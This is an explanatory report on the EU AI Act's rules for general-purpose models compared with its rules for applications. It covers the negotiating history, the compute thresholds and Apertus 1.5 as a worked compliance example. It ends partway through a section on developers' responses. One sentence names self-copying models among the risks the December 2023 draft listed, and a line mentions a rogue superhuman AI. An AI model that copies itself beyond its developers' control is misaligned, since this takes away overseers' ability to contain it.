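# The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose and frontier AI models, and how far they reach into corporate AI applications

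## How the AI Act treats models and applications separately

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, but most of its duties start later, in stages. It binds companies that put AI on the EU market, wherever they are based, and organisations in the EU that use AI in their work. It also covers firms outside the EU whose systems produce output for use in the EU. It exempts private use and systems built solely for military purposes or scientific research. A July 2026 law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), amended the Act. Better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, it postponed the heaviest duties on applications but did not change the dates for models.

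Most of the Act deals with applications and classifies them by use. Chapter V (Articles 51 to 56), which legislators added late in the negotiations, deals with the models that many of those applications now run on. The two sets of rules bind different companies and apply different tests. Much of the confusion about how far the Act reaches into a company comes from treating the two sets as one.

### A model and a system

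Suppose a bank wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions on its website. The European banking supervisor, EBA (2025), lists chatbots among the customer-support uses of AI in EU banks. Rather than train its own language model, the bank pays a developer for access to one. The model is a large neural network that takes in text and produces text, and it can translate a contract or write a computer program as readily as it can explain an overdraft fee. The bank's engineers add several things around the model: a chat window, standing instructions about tone and forbidden topics, a search function over the bank's product sheets, and a button that passes the customer to a human.

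Under the Act, the language model is a "general-purpose AI model" and the finished chatbot is an "AI system". Article 3 defines both terms, and the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces it, with the 2026 changes marked, in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A general-purpose AI model displays "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can go into many different products. An AI system is a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. According to *Recital 97*, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, a model is an essential component of a system but becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

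A product that keeps the versatility of the model inside it, such as an office assistant that drafts letters and checks spreadsheets, is a "general-purpose AI system" and still counts as a system under the Act. The Act has no separate category for AI agents, which are programs that carry out actions as well as producing text. In its answers to companies' questions, the European Commission treats a typical agent as a system with a general-purpose model inside, so both the rules for systems and the rules for models can apply.

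The distinction between models and systems is less clear in practice than in the recital, and firms can have an interest in where it is drawn. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of Clearview AI, an American company that trained a facial recognition system on up to three billion images. When regulators objected on privacy grounds, Clearview replied that its algorithm and its database were separate components, which would make the algorithm a neutral model. The company continued to operate in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Differences in privacy law explain most of that outcome, so the case is only weak evidence of how well the AI Act's definitions will work.

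### Who counts as what

A provider is anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. This also covers systems developed only for internal use, so a bank that builds a tool for its own staff is that tool's provider. A downstream provider is the provider of a system that contains a model, usually one from another firm. A deployer is an organisation that uses a system under its own authority.

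If the bank builds its chatbot and runs it under its own name, the model's developer is the provider of the model, and the bank is both the downstream provider and the deployer of the chatbot. If the bank instead buys a finished chatbot and leaves the seller's name on it, the seller is the downstream provider and the bank is only a deployer. A model developer that sells its own chat assistant is the provider of both the model and the assistant, and under Recital 97 it owes the duties for models as well as those for systems. If its own recruiters use the assistant, it is also a deployer.

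A company's role can also change after it buys an AI system. Under Article 25, a company that repurposes a system that was not high-risk for a high-risk use becomes the provider of a high-risk system. This could happen to a company that has written no software, for example if its personnel department uses a general office assistant to rank job applicants.

The rules for systems cover providers, deployers, importers and distributors, while the rules for models bind only the model's provider. The European Commission says, for example, that an employer that buys its staff licences for a model already on the EU market is not the model's provider and does not have to check whether the model complies.

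### The tiers for applications

The European Commission usually presents the rules for AI systems as a four-level pyramid. The top level contains the practices prohibited by Article 5, and the Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine of them. For instance, a bank may not use AI to infer its employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The Digital Omnibus added the ninth ban, which covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

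The high-risk tier, set out in Chapter III, comes below the bans. Software that sorts CVs for recruiters is a standard example. Its provider must run a risk management system, meet data quality standards, keep technical documentation, design the tool so that humans can oversee it, and put it through a conformity assessment before release. The deployer has fewer duties, which include following the instructions for use and assigning a competent person to oversight.

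An AI system can enter the high-risk tier by two routes. The first applies if the system is a safety component of a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or is itself such a product, and those laws also require an independent body to assess the product. The Commission gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example. The Digital Omnibus narrowed this route. Functions that serve only convenience, performance or quality control no longer count as safety components unless their failure would endanger health or safety. The Omnibus also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where the Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the separate EU law on machinery.

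The other route to high-risk status is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. A system must match a use on the list, not just operate in one of these areas. For banks, the important entry is assessing a person's creditworthiness. According to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines count bank accounts and mortgages as essential services but not premium credit cards or stock trading. On that reading, a bank could run two very similar scoring tools and have only one classed as high-risk.

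Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems from the high-risk category, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task or do preparatory work for a human assessment. A program that puts CVs into a uniform layout might qualify, but one that scores applicants would not, because a listed system that profiles people always stays high-risk. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

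A system's classification depends on its intended purpose, which the provider sets in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make it harder for providers to avoid the high-risk tier with a disclaimer. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended. Excluding a use in the terms of service would not help a provider whose marketing promotes it. The draft, published for consultation in May 2026, is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point. If the Commission's reading stands, many general office assistants could be classified as high-risk.

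The third level covers the transparency duties in Article 50 (Chapter IV). The bank's chatbot belongs here because customers must be told they are dealing with a machine. Deepfakes must be labelled. The pyramid's levels can overlap; for example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants and scores their answers would be subject to both transparency and high-risk duties.

All other AI systems, from spam filters to a program that forecasts how much cash a branch will need, fall into the lowest risk tier. The European Commission cites an estimate, made while it was preparing its proposal, that such systems would make up 85% of the total. Article 4 still obliges their providers and deployers to support their staff's understanding of AI, so the Commission's description of these systems as free of any requirements is slightly too strong. The Digital Omnibus softened that duty but did not abolish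 it.

### Chapter V beside the tiers

Chapter V regulates general-purpose models separately from the pyramid, and it covers a model based on the range of things the model can do. Providers of these models have a basic set of duties, mainly documentation and a copyright policy. If a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, it counts as a "model with systemic risk" and its provider also has safety duties. The Act uses the amount of computing used in training as a rough indicator of such capabilities.

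A developer's Chapter V duties don't depend on whether anyone uses its model for an Annex III purpose. A developer whose customers use its model only to write birthday poems has the same duties as it would if banks used the model to assess mortgages. A bank's duties depend on what it builds with the model. If it builds a website chatbot and a mortgage scorer on the same model, the chatbot requires little more than a notice to customers, while the scorer falls under the full high-risk regime.

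How a model is used still affects whether the model duties apply in limited cases. Under Recital 97, a company that develops a model and uses it only for internal processes is exempt from those duties, provided that the processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Models with systemic risk do not qualify for the exemption.

The European Commission, through its AI Office, alone enforces the rules for models, while national authorities supervise most systems. Since the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office also supervises systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, developed the underlying model, with exceptions that include certain systems from financial institutions. Normally, therefore, the AI Office supervises a developer's own chat assistant, while a national authority supervises a bank's chatbot built on another company's model.

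### The timetable after the 2026 changes

The dates below follow Articles 111 and 113 as amended. The last column gives the date that applied before the Digital Omnibus.

| Date | What starts to apply | Earlier date |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans; the duty on staff understanding of AI | Same |
| 2 August 2025 | Chapter V duties for providers of general-purpose models | Same |
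| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of Chapter V by the AI Office, with fines; most transparency duties | Same |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before 2 August 2026; the ninth ban | 2 August 2026 for marking; the ban is new |
| 2 August 2027 | Chapter V duties for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 | Same |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 |
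| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for Annex I products | 2 August 2027 |

The legislators postponed the high-risk dates because the technical standards and many national authorities were not ready. The European Commission had asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the standards by August 2025, and it acknowledges that they could not deliver in time. The delay did not affect the model rules, which the law firm Cooley lists among the provisions the Digital Omnibus left unchanged. Article 113 of the *EU AI Act* applied those rules, set out in Chapter V, from August 2025, but delayed the power to fine model providers under Article 101 until August 2026.

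The AI Act treats older applications and older models differently. A high-risk system already on the market when the high-risk duties start to apply to it is exempt from them until its design changes significantly, and the European Union confirmed in 2026 that further units of the same type are also exempt. A credit-scoring tool that a bank puts into service in November 2027 and does not change afterwards could stay exempt indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they have not changed. Models from before August 2025 only have until August 2027 to comply. This delay can also cover newer versions, because the European Commission treats all versions that a provider derives from one large initial training run as the same model, so a version released today may count as a model from before August 2025.

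### What "falls under the AI Act" can mean

The share of a company's AI that falls under the Act therefore depends on which of the Act's rules are meant. The bank's chatbot is an AI system, so in the loosest sense the Act covers it, along with nearly every other AI tool the bank uses. Article 50 applies because the chatbot talks to customers. It makes no decisions about credit or jobs, so it is not high-risk if the bank clearly limits its purpose. Chapter V covers the model it runs on, but the bank has no obligations under that chapter because another company is the model's provider.

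The commonly cited percentages, from about 5% to 25%, are estimates of the high-risk tier, which Chapter III covers. They don't measure the reach of Chapter V's rules for general-purpose models. To measure that for a company, one would count how many of its applications run on a general-purpose model and for how many such models it is the provider.

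## How rules for models were added during the negotiations

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained no rules for models. Gabriele Mazzini, the Commission official who led the drafting, confirmed this in a summer 2024 interview with Samila in *Artificial intelligence in Europe*. The rules for models, in Chapter V, came out of the later negotiations between the European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of the member states' governments. Both bodies have to agree on an EU law. They began with different ideas of what needed regulating, and three large governments changed their minds shortly before the negotiations ended.

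### The proposal of April 2021

The Commission built its proposal on EU product safety law. A manufacturer states what a product is for, the law classifies the product by how dangerous that purpose is, and the manufacturer checks it against the matching requirements before selling it. In *A law for foundation models* (2023), Kai Zenner, an adviser in Parliament to the German member Axel Voss, explained that this works for a toaster, which has one purpose, but not for a large language model, which has countless purposes, many of which its developer never foresaw. That left no single purpose to classify under the 2021 text. Zenner didn't blame the Commission much, because such models were still a niche when it prepared the law in 2019 and 2020.

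The gap mattered most to companies that bought models. In Zenner's example, a European firm builds OpenAI's GPT-4 into recruitment software and sells the software to a city. Recruitment is a high-risk use, and the firm chose that use, so under the 2021 proposal the firm would be responsible for the whole product, while OpenAI would have no obligations for the model. The firm could be fined up to 4% of its worldwide turnover, even for faults in training data it had never seen.

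### The Council's rules for general-purpose systems

Under Article 52a of an early Council draft, selling a general-purpose system did not by itself bring the system under the law, and whoever gave it a regulated purpose became its provider.

France held the Council's rotating presidency in the first half of 2022, which put it in charge of drafting. In May it circulated a replacement for the article, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil établissant des règles* (2022). Its stated aim was to divide duties more fairly between the providers of general-purpose systems and the companies that build high-risk products with them. Any general-purpose system that someone might use for a high-risk purpose would have to meet most of the high-risk requirements, including those on risk management, data quality, technical documentation and cybersecurity. Small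 and medium-sized firms would be exempt, as would any provider that excluded high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse.

The Czech presidency, which took over in July, kept the idea but postponed its effect. Under the September draft described by the Council of the EU (2022), the requirements would apply only after the Commission had adapted them to general-purpose systems through an implementing act, a piece of secondary legislation. The final version, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), gave the Commission up to 18 months after the law's entry into force to do this. The governments liked the arrangement because they would "keep the final say" over how the requirements applied. The German digital industry association Bitkom (2022) objected to leaving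 the matter to the implementing act because it thought a question with such consequences for companies belonged in the law itself.

EU governments were working on rules for general-purpose AI before ChatGPT came out, although many accounts treat the rules as a reaction to it. The member states' ambassadors unanimously approved the Council text on 18 November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and ministers adopted the text as the Council's position on 6 December. By then the governments had been working on duties for general-purpose AI for more than six months. However, their rule applied to systems, and it still depended on whether someone might put the system to a high-risk use.

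### Parliament's duties for foundation models

The European Parliament wrote its position after ChatGPT's release and chose to regulate models directly. Its *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), adopted on 14 June 2023, added Article 28b on "foundation models". Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* gives the definition as a model trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. The duties applied to the model's provider whether or not anyone used the model for something high-risk. The article did not cover companies that only used a foundation model, as Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) pointed out, though the rules for high-risk systems could still apply to them.

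Zenner counted nine duties and thought three stood out. A provider would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, with help from independent experts. It would have to test the model and show adequate levels of performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity. And it would have to document the model well enough for the companies building on it to understand it. Providers of generative models would also have to disclose their use of copyrighted training data. An April draft by Parliament's negotiators, *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain* (2023), included an even stricter measure, "know your business customer" checks. A developer would have had to collect a copy of each business customer's identity document and then check at random how customers were using the model.

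In the same draft, the negotiators explained that more and more applications depended on a few complex models, and that the companies building those applications had no control over how the models were made and little power to bargain with the developers. According to Zenner's essay, training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, so very few firms could build such a model and everyone else would be a customer. OpenAI also knew about some faults before any customer had chosen a use. For example, more than 60% of websites are in English, which skewed the training data towards English. A firm that builds a CV screener can test its own product for bias, but it can't inspect the training data or retrain the model, so a rule that makes only this firm responsible gives it a duty it can't carry out. This is the best argument for regulating models, and it doesn't depend on any prediction about dangerous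 future AI.

In the same essay, Zenner wrote that Article 28b was the product of a "first brainstorming" at the end of Parliament's deliberations and lacked detail. Its worst fault, in his view, was that it gave every developer, large or small, the same nine duties. Some start-ups might be unable to afford the compliance costs that OpenAI and Google could bear, so a rule meant to restrain the market leaders could end up protecting them. In a joint statement reported in ITPro's *European AI startups risk being "regulated out of existence"*, the industry group DigitalEurope warned that European start-ups might not survive the law as it stood. Zenner proposed applying Article 28b only to a short list of "systemic foundation models", which the Commission would draw up in the way it already designates very large online platforms under the Digital Services Act.

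### The French-German-Italian paper

Parliament, Council and Commission settle a final text in closed meetings called trilogues. By the autumn of 2023, their negotiators had agreed there on a similar tiered approach, with stricter controls for the most powerful models, according to ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*. In November, Italy, France and Germany circulated an informal paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), which rejected both the tiers and any binding rules of the kind Parliament wanted.

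They argued that the AI Act regulates applications and not technology, because the risks lie in what people do with AI systems. For foundation models they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Each developer would have to publish a model card, a short technical description including the number of parameters, the intended use, known limitations, and the results of bias studies and security tests. A governance body could check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first, but the EU could introduce them if developers repeatedly broke the codes over an observation period and didn't correct the breaches.

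Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* called this a U-turn, and it was one for France, whose presidency had written the Council's first binding duties 18 months earlier. The German digital minister, Volker Wissing, gave Reuters the economic motive in remarks that DailyAI reprinted, saying that Europe had to "regulate the applications and not the technology" if it wanted to compete at the top. By then Europe had its own developers at stake, chiefly Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. The three governments named neither company, but *Protect the EU AI Act*, a reply from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, presumed that their paper was meant to protect both. Mistral denied lobbying to block regulation, according to *France's Mistral dials up call for EU AI Act*, and objected instead to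 lawmakers turning a law about applications into one about model makers.

The worry about European developers was reasonable when applied to Article 28b. It is less clear why that worry led the three governments to oppose tiers, which would have spared smaller developers the heavier duties. According to The Decoder, they argued that customers might trust small European providers less if the rules bound only the big, mostly American ones. That argument seems weak, because a small developer that wanted this trust could have chosen to follow the stricter rules.

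Their objection about principle has held up better. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 article in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*, also calls the category of general-purpose models "inconsistent with a truly risk-based approach". If the law is supposed to match duties to likely harm, it is odd that a developer's duties don't depend on what its customers do with the model.

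Defenders of model rules responded within days. The Future of Life Institute disputed the claim that no other product is regulated at this level, pointing out that companies such as OpenAI charge for access to the models themselves. The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* records a similar analogy with telecoms, in which a foundation model would be a kind of wholesale component. Amnesty International's secretary general, Agnès Callamard, accused the three governments of bowing to industry and called innovation versus regulation a false dichotomy, as reported in ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023). The Future of Life Institute overstated its case when it described the plan as exempting foundation models from regulation entirely, since model cards would have been compulsory. The three governments accepted that developers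 owe their customers information and some security against abuse, but disagreed with Parliament about whether the law should spell out those duties and punish a first breach.

### The December 2023 compromise

Spain held the Council presidency by then and had to find a text that both Parliament and the three governments could accept. Its draft of 28 November, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), applied rules to the model itself, as Parliament wanted. It also made codes of practice the main way to comply, which was closer to the three governments' position. The draft kept the tiers. A model would count as having high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP (single arithmetic steps), and as having wide reach if it had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The presidency assured the governments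 that the draft contained "only very limited obligations".

A week later, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a draft dated 6 December, tightened the rules for the upper tier and loosened them for other models. It lowered the computing threshold for the upper tier tenfold, to 10^25 FLOP, and dropped the presumption based on business users. Mazzini told Samila that computing power was "the only somewhat clear criterion" available. The draft also required adversarial testing for upper-tier models, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Only upper-tier providers now had to evaluate their models by state-of-the-art methods, which the November draft had required of every provider. Open-source models below that tier no longer needed the technical documentation.

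The negotiators announced a political agreement on 8 December. Some governments remained unhappy with the rules for models but did not stop the law. The International Bar Association reports that they had discussed forming a blocking minority in the Council, where four states can be enough to block a law. The table compares the result with the two positions that had been furthest apart.

| | Parliament, June 2023 | France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Final Act |
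|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All foundation models, with the same duties | All foundation models, with no tiers | All general-purpose models, with extra duties for those with systemic risk |
| Assessing and reducing risks | Every provider, with independent experts | Left to codes of conduct | Only providers of models with systemic risk |
| Information about the model | Extensive documentation | Compulsory model card | Documentation for authorities and for downstream providers |
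| Copyright | Disclosure of protected training data by providers of generative models | Not mentioned | Copyright policy and public summary of training content, for all models |
| Open-source models | Same duties | Not mentioned | No documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk |
| Legal force | Binding | Codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first | Binding, with a voluntary code as one way to show compliance |

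Parliament won the principle that model developers should have binding duties. The Commission can fine developers that fail to meet them, and the copyright duties cover more models than Article 28b did. In exchange, Parliament gave up risk management for ordinary models and the compulsory use of independent experts, so the remaining duties for most developers are largely paperwork.

The three governments lost on sanctions and on tiers, but they got other parts of their paper into the law. A code, drafted later with the industry's participation, became the normal route to compliance. The documentation that the December draft required from every provider overlaps heavily with the model card in their paper, including the number of parameters, and a footnote proposed a recital on using model cards for this purpose. A developer the size of Mistral or Aleph Alpha would face few duties as long as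 its models stayed out of the upper tier, and fewer still if it released them as open source. If it trained a model to compete with the largest American ones, it would face the full set of duties.

In 2022 the Council proposed high-risk requirements for general-purpose systems, but the final Act did not keep them as a separate regime. Part of the proposal reappears in the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk systems. Their test for excluding high-risk uses is close to the exception that France wrote in May 2022.

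### Mazzini's criticism and the case for the chapter

Mazzini left the Commission in July 2024 and has become the best-known critic of the negotiators' changes to the proposal. "We did not want to regulate AI as a technology," he said in Aurora Live's *Inside the EU AI Act* (2025), and he thinks rules for foundation models make the law harder to keep up to date. In the slides for an August 2025 lecture, *EU AI Act*, he listed the move from regulating applications to regulating models among the changes that had made the law too complicated. He also called the model rules "vague", with the essential details left to the code of practice.

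He went further the next month in an interview with the Swiss newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*, which Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* quotes in English. He said ChatGPT had put lawmakers under "enormous time pressure", and talk of apocalypse had added to it. He also said everyone wanted to show voters a finished law before the terms of the Commission and Parliament ended in 2024. His advice on the Act was to "stop it and undo what already applies", or else change it substantially, and he now doubted whether AI technology should be regulated at all. He was milder in Spence's *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*, where he said he still believed in regulating AI but would start sector by sector, with a few clearly defined high-risk uses and real exemptions for small firms.

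The charge of haste is hard to dispute, because even people who wanted rules for models confirm it. Zenner, one of them, told Sickinghe in *AI Act in progress* that Parliament and Council never discussed the training-data summary in depth because they ran out of time. The text is also vague. A provider in the upper tier must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", but the article doesn't specify how much mitigation is enough.

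The chapter on models is not necessarily what went wrong with the Act. Fredrik Erixon, a trade economist who wants the whole law replaced, disagreed with Mazzini on this point in *Should the EU Pause its AI Act?*. In his view, the Act's basic legal concepts were already a serious problem before rules for models were added. ChatGPT was also not the only reason for adding those rules, since France had made a proposal in May 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

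The main question is whether a law about uses should cover models at all. Zenner's essay is still the fullest defence of doing so, though he wrote it two years before Mazzini's interviews. He argues that a law confined to uses still regulates models, because it makes the last company in the supply chain responsible for them. In Europe, that company will often be a small one with an American supplier. Mazzini would prefer to close specific legal gaps, but lawmakers would still have to decide who is responsible for a defect that only the supplier can see or repair.

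The December 2023 draft also named risks that the high-risk uses in Annex III leave out: help with building chemical or biological weapons, attacks on computer systems, and models that copy themselves. A developer can test its model for such abilities before release, whatever its customers plan to do with it. Zenner thought that the AI Act was a poor fit for the most extreme of these dangers, a rogue superhuman AI, and that governments should deal with that remote possibility at the international level.

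## What the law asks of an ordinary general-purpose model

Only a few of the most capable models fall into the upper tier. Providers of all other general-purpose models have only the duties in Articles 53 and 54. Apertus 1.5, a Swiss language model, illustrates these duties. The Swiss National AI Institute, a joint institute of ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed it as an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and run it on their own computers. The institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a disclosure form that the Act requires, gives 14 July 2026 as the date the model went on the EU market. The rules for models had applied for almost a year by then, so Apertus 1.5 gets no transition period.

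### Whether Apertus counts

The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) applies however the provider distributes the model, but excludes models that developers use only for research or prototyping before release. Apertus easily meets the definition because its training text covers more than 1,000 languages and includes law, medicine and mathematics, and it was also trained on images and audio. But the definition sets no numerical threshold, so it doesn't help much in less obvious cases.

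The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply a rule of thumb. A model should count if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. For a typical language model, the developer can estimate the computing by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. The six stands for roughly two operations per parameter to predict each token and four to correct the model afterwards. The larger version of Apertus 1.5 has 70 billion parameters, and the institute reports 17 trillion tokens of text:

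6 × (70 × 10^9) × (17 × 10^12) ≈ 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about 70 times the threshold for a general-purpose model and about 70% of the 10^25 FLOP at which the Act presumes systemic risk, so a very large model can still be "ordinary" in the legal sense. The true amount of compute is probably higher, because the calculation leaves out the images and audio. A model of this size trained on 24 trillion tokens of text would have crossed into the upper tier.

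A model can also exceed 10^23 FLOP and still fall outside the rules. The guidelines give the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to transcribe speech. It generates text, and its training compute is ten times the threshold, but it isn't a general-purpose model if transcription is all it does well. The European Commission treats models that only compose music or sharpen images the same way. Conversely, an unusually versatile model below the threshold would count as general-purpose.

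The Act's recitals suggest a billion parameters as a sign of generality. The European Commission's guidelines instead set a threshold of 10^23 FLOP of training compute, because compute reflects both model size and the amount of training data. The Commission admits that compute is an imperfect proxy. Of the eight models it examined to set the threshold, one with 3.8 billion parameters was below it and one with 600 million was above it. The guidelines don't bind providers or courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

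### Documentation and the EU representative

The provider of a general-purpose model has up to five duties. The table shows who sees the result of each duty and whether it applies to an open-source model like Apertus.

| Duty | Who sees the result | Applies to open-source models below the upper tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 53(1)(a), Annex XI) | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | No |
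| Information for downstream providers (Article 53(1)(b), Annex XII) | Companies that build on the model | No |
| Copyright policy (Article 53(1)(c)) | Publication is optional | Yes |
| Summary of training content (Article 53(1)(d)) | Everyone | Yes |
| EU representative, for providers outside the EU (Article 54) | The AI Office | No |

Annex XI sets the minimum content of the technical documentation. The provider must describe the model's intended tasks, its architecture and number of parameters, how it was trained and tested, where the data came from, and how much computing and energy the training used. Nobody has to approve this file, but the European Commission's *Article 53* requires the provider to keep it up to date and give it to the authorities if they ask.

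The provider must offer the second file to customers without waiting for a request. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on model providers, the file covers the model's intended tasks and acceptable use policy, its input and output formats, the tools needed to build it into a product, and the type and origin of its training data. Under Article 53, the file must enable customers to understand what the model can and can't do and to meet their own duties under the Act. The provider may still protect its trade secrets.

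The Transparency chapter of the Code of Practice combines both files into one form that marks which items go to the AI Office, to national authorities or to downstream providers. Providers that sign the Code agree to keep old versions of the form for ten years after the model's release, and normally to answer a customer's request for further information within 14 days.

A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before releasing the model. The representative checks that the provider has met its duties, keeps a copy of the technical documentation for ten years and deals with the AI Office. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the arrangement and inform the AI Office. Some firms sell this service. Mätzler, a partner in one of them, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for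 information* that by August 2026 the AI Office expected providers to have a representative in place.

### The copyright policy

A 2019 EU directive allows anyone to copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, if they have lawful access to the works and the rights holder has not opted out. On the web, rights holders usually opt out with robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should not visit. Article 53 of the AI Act requires model providers to have a policy for following EU copyright law and, in particular, for finding and obeying these opt-outs.

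The Code's Copyright chapter turns this into specific commitments. According to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), signatories must use crawlers that respect robots.txt and other agreed machine-readable signals. They also promise to reduce the risk that products built on their models reproduce protected works. They may not get around paywalls, and they must accept complaints from rights holders.

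The Swiss institute has not signed the Code, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act. Its public summary describes measures that are in some ways stricter than the Code's. The institute removed pages from websites that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, including pages in older crawls going back to 2013. It also used a training method called Goldfish loss, which gives the model no feedback on about one token in 50. The model never learns to predict those tokens, so it should be unable to recite long passages word for word. However, the training data runs to April 2026, and the institute used the same opt-out list as for the first Apertus, so it may have missed sites that opted out after January 2025.

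It is still unsettled whether the text and data mining exception covers AI training. The question has reached the Court of Justice in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advises the judges that they need not answer it, because nothing indicates that Google trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles. Szpunar still gives his view that training involves copying, but that the copying neither conflicts with the normal exploitation of the works nor unreasonably harms the rights holders. The opinion doesn't bind the Court. If the judges agree with him, opt-outs will be rights holders' main protection against unlicensed training, and that protection will depend heavily on how well providers obey them.

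### The public summary of training content

The summary is the only one of these documents that every provider must publish. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the Commission's six-page template part by part. The provider first identifies itself and the model and gives the rough size of the training data, then lists its sources, and finally explains how it handled opt-outs and illegal content. According to a second *General FAQ* from the European Commission, this one on the template, the summary must be public by the time the model goes on the market. If the provider trains the model further on new data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

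The completed form for Apertus 1.5 is eight pages long. The institute names 18 large public datasets, six each for text, audio and images, and links to a full list. Many of the text datasets derive from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The institute says it licensed no data commercially, obtained none from private sources and did not train on its users' conversations.

Even this form has gaps. The institute ticked "yes" for using crawlers but didn't name them or the sites they visited. It also ticked "yes" for synthetic data, meaning training material that an AI model generated, but didn't name the model. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires these details. A provider must describe its crawlers and list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content. Small and medium-sized firms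 need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains.

Providers don't have to list individual works or disclose the proportions in which they mixed their sources. They also don't have to list domains for text from a ready-made public dataset, since the template treats such a dataset as a single item, so a developer that relies on packaged web data can fill in the form correctly without naming any websites.

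### What open source changes

Open-source developers are exempt from the two documentation duties and the duty to appoint a representative. The Act's recitals justify this partly because open models benefit research and the economy, and partly because anyone can inspect a published model. But publishing the weights reveals little about the training data, so these developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of that data. They must also cooperate with the authorities.

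The conditions are stricter than the everyday meaning of "open source". Users must be free to obtain, run, change and pass on the model, and the provider must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. In its guidelines, the European Commission rejects licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, or that require a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of users. The provider may require credit, and may forbid uses that pose a serious danger to safety or fundamental rights if the restrictions are proportionate.

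The provider also can't charge for the model. The European Commission counts it as charging if people can use the model only through the provider's own website and that site carries advertising, or if users must hand over personal data for anything beyond security. The provider can still earn money from services around the model, such as optional paid support, without losing the exemption.

The first Apertus had a permissive licence that allowed commercial use, and if version 1.5 has the same terms, it should qualify for the exemption. This would explain why the institute left the field for an EU representative empty, even though Switzerland is outside the EU. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so if a later version of Apertus passed 10^25 FLOP, the institute would have to provide both sets of documentation, appoint a representative and meet the additional safety duties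 for such models.

### What developers have done so far

Hugging Face, the website where the institute publishes Apertus, is the largest platform for sharing AI models. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) used it to see how developers were responding to the Act. They collected public repositories created up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine model providers. Their data included about 4.2 million repository cards (the descriptions that accompany models, datasets and demo applications), a million discussions and more than 70 million records of changes. They searched these for the Act's name and number, and two people classified every match by hand.

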